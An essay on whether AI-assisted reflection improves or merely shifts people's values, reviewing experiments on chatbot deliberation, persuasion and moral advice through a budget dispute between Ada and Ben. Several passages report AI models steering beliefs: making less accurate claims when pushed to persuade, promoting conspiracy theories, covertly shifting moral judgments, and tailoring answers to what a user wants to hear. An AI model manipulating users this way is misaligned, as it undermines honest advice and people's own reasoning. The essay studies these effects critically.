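Suppose Ada and Ben both value every unit equally and have equal weights, and Ada has found a way for clinics to treat 30% more patients with the same budget. If Ben raises her weight to 0.55 in return, he keeps 45 units, which now treat as many patients as 58.5 did before. Ada has 55 units instead of 50, and patients are better off too. Ben would gain from any deal that left him more than about 38.5 units.

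Ben can't judge Ada's idea before he hears it, and once he has heard it he has no need to give her anything for it. An AI system that both trust could examine the idea in confidence and tell Ben roughly how valuable it is. Or Ben could promise Ada a higher weight on the condition that his clinics treat more patients next year. He might do better to offer her units instead of weight, since a higher weight would also give her more influence over the marsh.

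Moral insights are harder to trade for weight, because nobody can count their benefits the way they can count patients saved. Ben could promise Ada extra weight for any argument that changes his mind about herons, but he would then have a reason to deny that any had. If he did change his mind and was honest about it, he would start spending some of his own half on wildlife, which may be all that Ada wanted. She would usually do better to offer such arguments without asking for weight in return.

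### Keeping to the terms

A contract made behind a veil of ignorance still has to hold after the parties learn their positions. Someone who accepted a gamble may feel cheated after losing it, especially if reflection has since changed his values. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that superintelligent AI could make unbreakable contracts. Such a contract would stop Ben from leaving, but it wouldn't make him think the outcome was fair.

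Political scientists use the term losers' consent for people's willingness to accept as legitimate a decision that went against them. Fulay and colleagues studied it in an experiment on workplace policies. Their map of opinions raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations among people whom the AI hadn't interviewed beforehand. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by about half as much, and the evidence for that was weaker. The map had no meaningful effect on which policies they supported. If this carried over to Ben, it would be enough for a contract to work, because he would only have to keep to the terms, even if he still disagreed with Ada.

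Among people whom the AI had interviewed, the map raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that they may have felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse when it went against them. One person interviewed afterwards said that a vote going the right way meant "they must have listened", but a defeat would mean nobody had heard. Ben could feel the same about a contract he had spent weeks helping to write.

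The participants never chose the voting rule or took a gamble on who would benefit from it, so the experiment doesn't show whether agreeing on terms in advance makes losing easier to accept. It does show how easily trust can be misplaced. The researchers arranged for everyone to lose and chose the profiles each person saw so that average support matched the announced result. Some participants suspected that the percentages weren't real, but hearing their own recordings convinced them that the profiles were genuine. The profiles were genuine but not a fair sample. If the shared AI tells Ben that the contract now gives Ada two thirds of the budget, he should ask for the full calculation and have someone outside Ada's side check it.

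## Does AI-assisted reflection improve people's values or only change them?

A contract agreed in advance can reward Ada for reflecting first without anyone showing that her new values are better than her old ones. People who want reflected values to count for more must show that they are better, because that is their only reason for taking units from Ben. The answer also matters to every other view except equal weights. If reflection mostly moves people in whatever direction their AI system leans, then giving Ben the same month would only expose him to the same influence, and a forecast of his reflected views would only predict what an AI system could persuade him to accept.

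No experiment can directly measure whether someone's values have improved, because the judges would first have to agree on which values are better. Researchers can measure how far people's values shift, in which direction, and whether the shift depends on things that shouldn't matter, such as which chatbot they happened to use.

### Seven minutes with a neutral chatbot

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most similar to Ada's month. The team, from Google DeepMind and MIT, studied 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three.

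Each participant read a neutral briefing on one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. They rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7, spent seven minutes on a task and rated it again. Then each group discussed the policy by text for ten minutes, and everyone gave a final rating.

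In about a third of the groups, members talked to a chatbot instructed to stay neutral. It helped them separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and consider how an opponent might argue. In another third, members answered similar questions alone in writing. The rest watched an unrelated video.

A language model then scored the discussions on a standard index, on which people score higher for giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and looking for common ground. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, so about 62% of them scored above the median video group. Written reflection produced no detectable gain. The chatbot's benefit appeared in groups whose members disagreed at the start, as Ada and Ben do.

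Google's Gemma 4 both ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so habits that people picked up from the chatbot may have raised their scores. Li and colleagues found that Gemma's scores agreed well with those of a second Google model and with human ratings of 108 messages. But a group that argues well can still reach a bad conclusion.

The changes of opinion tell us more about Ada's claim.

| | Chatbot | Writing | Video |
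|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between support, neutrality and opposition before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average movement before the discussion, in points | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average movement from first rating to last, in points | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Narrowing of the gap between a group's most distant members during the discussion, in points | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

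AI help affected when people changed their views more than how much they changed them. People who had watched the video caught up once they started talking to one another. The average direction of change was also similar after every task. People turned somewhat against facial recognition and work requirements, and their views on broadcasting hardly changed. Li and colleagues conclude that the chatbot did not systematically steer anyone, which is reasonable for this chatbot and these three policies.

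This weakens Ada's case for extra weight. If Ben would move as far as she has once the two of them talk, she has only moved sooner, and a conversation would address that better than a change in the weights. The result better supports reflecting before she negotiates, because people who had used the chatbot argued better afterwards. They also reported more empathy for the other side than people who had reflected in writing. However, the participants spent only seven minutes on a public policy and had no budget to lose, so the result may be a poor guide to a month of reflection on the moral standing of herons.

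People who reflected in writing ended up with slightly more extreme positions than people who watched the video, so preparing Ben by only giving him a list of questions to consider alone might harden his views.

The narrowing gaps are weaker evidence that reflection brings people together. The differences between the three figures are small, and each describes what happened within groups. One group could come to support a policy while another came to oppose it, and both would count as having converged.

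### The experiment that is missing

Everyone within a group received the same treatment, so participants who had used the chatbot never met those who had watched the video. Li and colleagues name this as a limitation. They hope that one person's reflection might improve the discussion for everyone. Ada might do that for Ben, or she might just out-argue him, and only a study with mixed groups could show which is more likely.

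An experiment on mixed pairs could use real charitable donations as its stakes, as Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) did in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. They had 879 people, in groups of three, help divide $7,200 among nine charities, with an AI facilitator in some of the discussions. The facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but they shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator, mostly because it seemed inclusive, although it didn't make participation more equal.

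In the missing experiment, researchers would recruit pairs who disagree about how to divide a sum between two causes, such as a wildlife charity and a clinic. Each pair would first agree on a split and on equal weights. The researchers would then randomly assign a week of AI-assisted reflection to both partners, neither, only the clinic's supporter or only the wildlife charity's supporter. Half of those who reflected would use one company's model and half another's.

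Each pair could then renegotiate its agreement. The researchers would record the new split, who had moved towards whom, and whether the partner without help had accepted a lower weight. Afterwards that partner would get the same week of help and say whether they still accepted the agreement. If most did, the head start would look fairly harmless. If many felt they had given away something they now cared about, Ben would have good reason to insist on waiting.

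The experiment would need about 1,000 pairs, or about 250 in each condition, to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of five percentage points at the usual level of significance. This assumes that the splits vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

### When the chatbot takes a side

Li and colleagues designed their chatbot's instructions to keep it neutral, and they stress that ordinary commercial chatbots work differently. Ada's system might favor one side without her noticing. Studies of deliberate persuasion show how much such a system could change her views.

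Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a position on a political issue. Models instructed simply to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group, and those instructed to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

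The more checkable claims a model made, the more persuasive it tended to be, but the most persuasive methods also made models less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to invent information made it less accurate but not significantly more persuasive, so the falsehoods themselves don't seem to be what persuaded people.

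So how much Ada learned in a month doesn't show that she reasoned well. Ben should start by checking her facts, before she gets any extra weight for being better informed.

Waiting before reopening the agreement would also help. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. If Ada spent a month away from her AI system and then stated her values again, some of its influence might have worn off. The views that remained would be more stable, but they could still be wrong.

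In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI is more persuasive when it argues for the truth. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. In the first study, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

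The participants' own impressions were a poor guide to whether the AI had improved their beliefs. People whom the AI had argued towards a conspiracy theory rated its arguments as stronger, and said they had learned more, than people whom it had argued away from one. Ada may sincerely report that her month was full of new information and good arguments, but that doesn't by itself show that her values improved, because some of the people argued towards a conspiracy theory could have said the same.

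Truth had an advantage when the researchers told the model to use only accurate claims, as they did in the third study. The model then raised belief by only 4.6 points but lowered it by 11.0. In the fourth study, newer models differed widely when told to promote a theory. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points.

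After a second conversation rebutted the false claims, people in the first study believed the theory less than they had at the start. Ben could ask for the same test, in which someone outside Ada's side would go through the records of her month, tell her which claims were false and ask what she still believed.

If her belief about shade trees survived that, it would deserve more trust. Her concern for herons is harder to test, because a system can mislead people with true statements. In the first study, belief rose by 10.7 points even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting conspiracy theories. A film of a dying heron may contain no false claims, and fact-checking cannot settle how the bird's suffering compares with a patient's.

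### Moral advice

Experiments on moral questions come closer to Ada's change of values. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o for *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. One reasoned from moral rules, and the other from what would produce the most well-being overall. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed them a week later with one of the chatbots, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

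People moved towards whichever theory their chatbot followed. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how strongly they leaned towards rules, and by 0.98 in how strongly they leaned towards overall well-being. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. In a second experiment, the changes carried over to people's opinions of real policies.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to reward reflection regardless of the conclusions it leads to. Both groups discussed the same dilemmas at length with equally capable help, and chance determined which theory each person moved towards. A rule that gave extra weight to people who had reflected would reward both groups. If Ada's system counted suffering wherever it occurred, and another system stressed duties to the sick, her position on the marsh could depend on which subscription she had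 bought.

She might not notice the influence. The 53 participants in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* rated the chatbot that was trying to change their judgments as no more convincing than a neutral one. When it pushed them to be stricter about acts they had thought fairly mild, their ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale, and stood at 4.7 two weeks later. When it pushed the same people to be more lenient about acts they had thought serious, their ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and were 7.0 two weeks later.

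The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme first answers tend to drift that way anyway. The researchers report that this drift doesn't explain their results. But ratings of the acts in the neutral conversations started near the middle, so they had less room to drift, which makes them a weak comparison.

An AI system's advice can also depend on how someone asks for it. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) kept the moral conflict the same while varying how the story was told and how the model had to answer. Four models often changed their verdicts when the story was told from a different point of view, and they reversed even more of them when the form of the question changed. Ada might therefore have received different advice about the marsh if she had described it from a doctor's position. Inconsistent advice can still sway people.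 *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), an early experiment, found that ChatGPT influenced people who knew they were talking to a chatbot, and that they underestimated its effect.

People may also rely on AI more as they see it do well. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, participants preferred an AI's ethical advice in 27% of dilemmas at first, and in 47% once its quality was evident. Such trust can be reasonable, but a good record on ordinary dilemmas is weak evidence that Ada's system is right about wild animals.

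How she used the advice also matters. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) distinguishes deferring to an adviser from taking inspiration from one. For example, Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or he can point to the window so she can see for herself. Learning later that he is unreliable would give her reason to doubt that it is raining if she had only his word for it, but not if she had looked. Landes and colleagues want moral advisers to ask people questions, much as the neutral chatbot did in Li and colleagues' experiment, instead of telling them what to do.

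Ben could ask Ada to defend her new view without her AI system, against objections she hasn't heard. If she managed it, he would have some evidence that the view was her own. He still wouldn't know whether it was better than her old one, because people who have been talked into a mistake can often give reasons for it.

These results should also affect the adviser who would have given Ada's view 60 of the 100 seats, assuming that reflected opinions are right 65% of the time and first opinions 55%. Suppose the adviser now thinks it equally likely that Ada's month was reflection of this kind or that her system steered her and left her right only half the time. Her opinion is then right 57.5% of the time on average, and her view gets 53 seats. If the chance that she reflected in this way fell below one in three, her view would get fewer than half the seats.

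### Philosophers and the order of questions

Perhaps people need years of practice, rather than a month, before reflection makes their judgments more reliable. Professional philosophers have had that practice. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether it protects them from two well-known biases.

Philosophers and other academics considered versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by causing one person's death. Different participants saw the versions in different orders. They also considered a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, described in terms of either lives saved or deaths. Neither the order nor the wording changes what is at stake.

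Both affected the philosophers' answers at least as much as the other academics'. Making people wait and encouraging them to consider other versions of the case didn't reduce the effects. Philosophers who said they were experts on these issues, or that they had held a stable opinion beforehand, were no less affected.

The study suggests that time spent reflecting is a poor basis for value weights. If a career of reflection doesn't stop the order of two questions from affecting someone's answer, Ada needs better evidence than a month of reflection. However, the study measured answers to short survey questions, and philosophers may do better in their published work, which colleagues criticise for years.

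AI could help Ada test whether the order of reflection explains her side's conclusions about the marsh. Her side has many members, so the system could ask half of them to think about clinics first and the other half about herons first. If both halves reached similar conclusions, Ben could rule out order as the explanation. If they didn't, Ada would have a practical case of Carlsmith's worry that the order of experiences shapes what an idealised person values.

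### Where longer reflection might lead

Ada could accept all this and argue that the errors would disappear over time. If she and Ben would eventually reach the same values, and she is further along, the shared AI might as well start moving in her direction now.

There are reasons to expect people's values to converge as they reflect. Many moral disagreements may come from factual mistakes, or from reasoning errors that people would admit once someone pointed them out. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they predict different consequences. AI systems could help with both kinds of error. People with very different outlooks already agree on the value of health and autonomy, and many societies have moved in the same direction on slavery, democracy and the position of women. If growing wisdom caused that movement, more reflection should continue it.

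In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill find these arguments weak. Health is useful for almost any aim, so people can agree on its value while disagreeing about aims. Agreement can also come from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also think that people's views are close together partly because they have reflected so little. Two people who walk from the same spot in directions five degrees apart are only 0.9 metres from each other after ten metres, but almost nine miles from each other after a hundred miles. AI systems could let people reflect much more, and different advisers could lead them in different directions. If this view is right, Ada and Ben's past agreement is weak evidence that they would agree after long reflection.

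Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument covers two possibilities about morality. If moral realism is true, there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, and reflection might well lead people to the same beliefs about them. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that most people would find the truth strange and that many would not act on it. Ben, for example, might drain the marsh even after becoming convinced that herons matter.

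Ada's case for extra weight is strongest if realism is true, because she could then be closer to the truth than Ben is, but she would still need evidence that she is. The strangeness of her view doesn't count against it if the truth is strange, but most strange views are false.

Under antirealism, there are no moral facts, and what is good for a person may depend on what they would want after ideal reflection, as in the theory Carlsmith examines. Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason for different people to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who agree that only pleasure matters must decide which experiences are most valuable and how far to trust their intuitions when these conflict with a simple theory. Without moral facts, nothing outside the two people settles these choices.

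Ada's new values might then be better by her own standards, but that gives her no claim on Ben's half of the budget, because his values could improve by his own standards while moving further from hers.

This argument against convergence is strongest for Moorhouse and MacAskill's question of whether people would agree closely enough to make nearly the best possible use of the whole future. Ada and Ben need much less agreement, since they could disagree about the nature of pleasure and still agree to build the clinic across the road. People who talk to each other also tend to come closer in their views, as the groups in Li and colleagues' experiment did, whereas the two walkers never meet. So Ada and Ben may well come to agree on more than they do now, but neither can assume that only the other's views will change.

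Bentham's Bulldog suggests treating convergence among AI systems with different training as a sign that they are tracking the truth. Ada's side could apply this to people. If users of several unrelated systems started from different positions and came to care about wild animals, her claim to be ahead of Ben would be stronger.

The systems might also agree for a bad reason. An episode of Forethought's podcast discusses the danger that developers will select against moral conclusions that seem weird, and so lock in something mediocre. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* similarly argues that training an AI system to share human aims can suppress or distort its philosophical reasoning. If every large company discouraged its models from dwelling on wild animals, the models' agreement with Ben would be only weak evidence that he was right.

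### Recognising good reasoning

All these tests check for signs of bad reasoning. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, doubts that anyone knows what good reasoning about values is. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai asks why almost nobody is working on the problem. (Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how to do it.) If Ada and Ben found a judge they both accepted, the regress of certifiers would stop, but Dai's concern would remain because the judge might not know what to look for.

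Dai describes philosophy as a tree of arguments, replies and replies to those replies. If every argument had five replies, the tenth round would contain almost ten million of them, so anyone who explores the tree has to choose which branches to follow. Philosophers who have read the same part of the tree still disagree about the conclusion. If Ada's system chose the branches, it could have shaped her view without making a bad argument.

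AI might make this worse. Dai points out that developers train AI systems with huge amounts of data and quick feedback, and that philosophy offers little of either. Systems could therefore become better at persuading people with plausible arguments than at making philosophical progress. But Dai has also raised the possibility that AI could speed up philosophy more than science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experimental results.

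Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful. People know many things they can't verify, such as that the universe didn't come into existence five minutes ago already looking old. AI systems may be able to copy whatever lets people know such things. This is a fair reply to the claim that unverifiable questions have no knowable answers. It helps less with the marsh, where sensible people disagree and nobody can point to an obvious mistake.

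One commenter on Dai's post suspected that there is no correct way to do philosophy, and argued that people reason better when they test their ideas by building things such as companies and institutions. Dai accepts that there may be no correct way. Another commenter replied that if there isn't one, people have a more urgent need to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before they hand questions over to AI. Ada and Ben could make that decision for their next question before either starts to reflect on it.

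Dai's doubts count against giving Ada more weight. If nobody can reliably recognise good reasoning about values, there is no reliable basis for giving her ten of Ben's units for it. But the doubts don't show that Ben's first opinion is sound either, and they don't excuse him for ignoring her arguments.

Dai also wonders whether AI systems will give different people different answers to the same philosophical question. Ben could test this by asking Ada's system her questions from a new account, once as someone who loves birds and once as someone who runs a clinic. If its answers matched what each persona seemed to want to hear, both Ben and Ada would have a specific reason to doubt her month of reflection.
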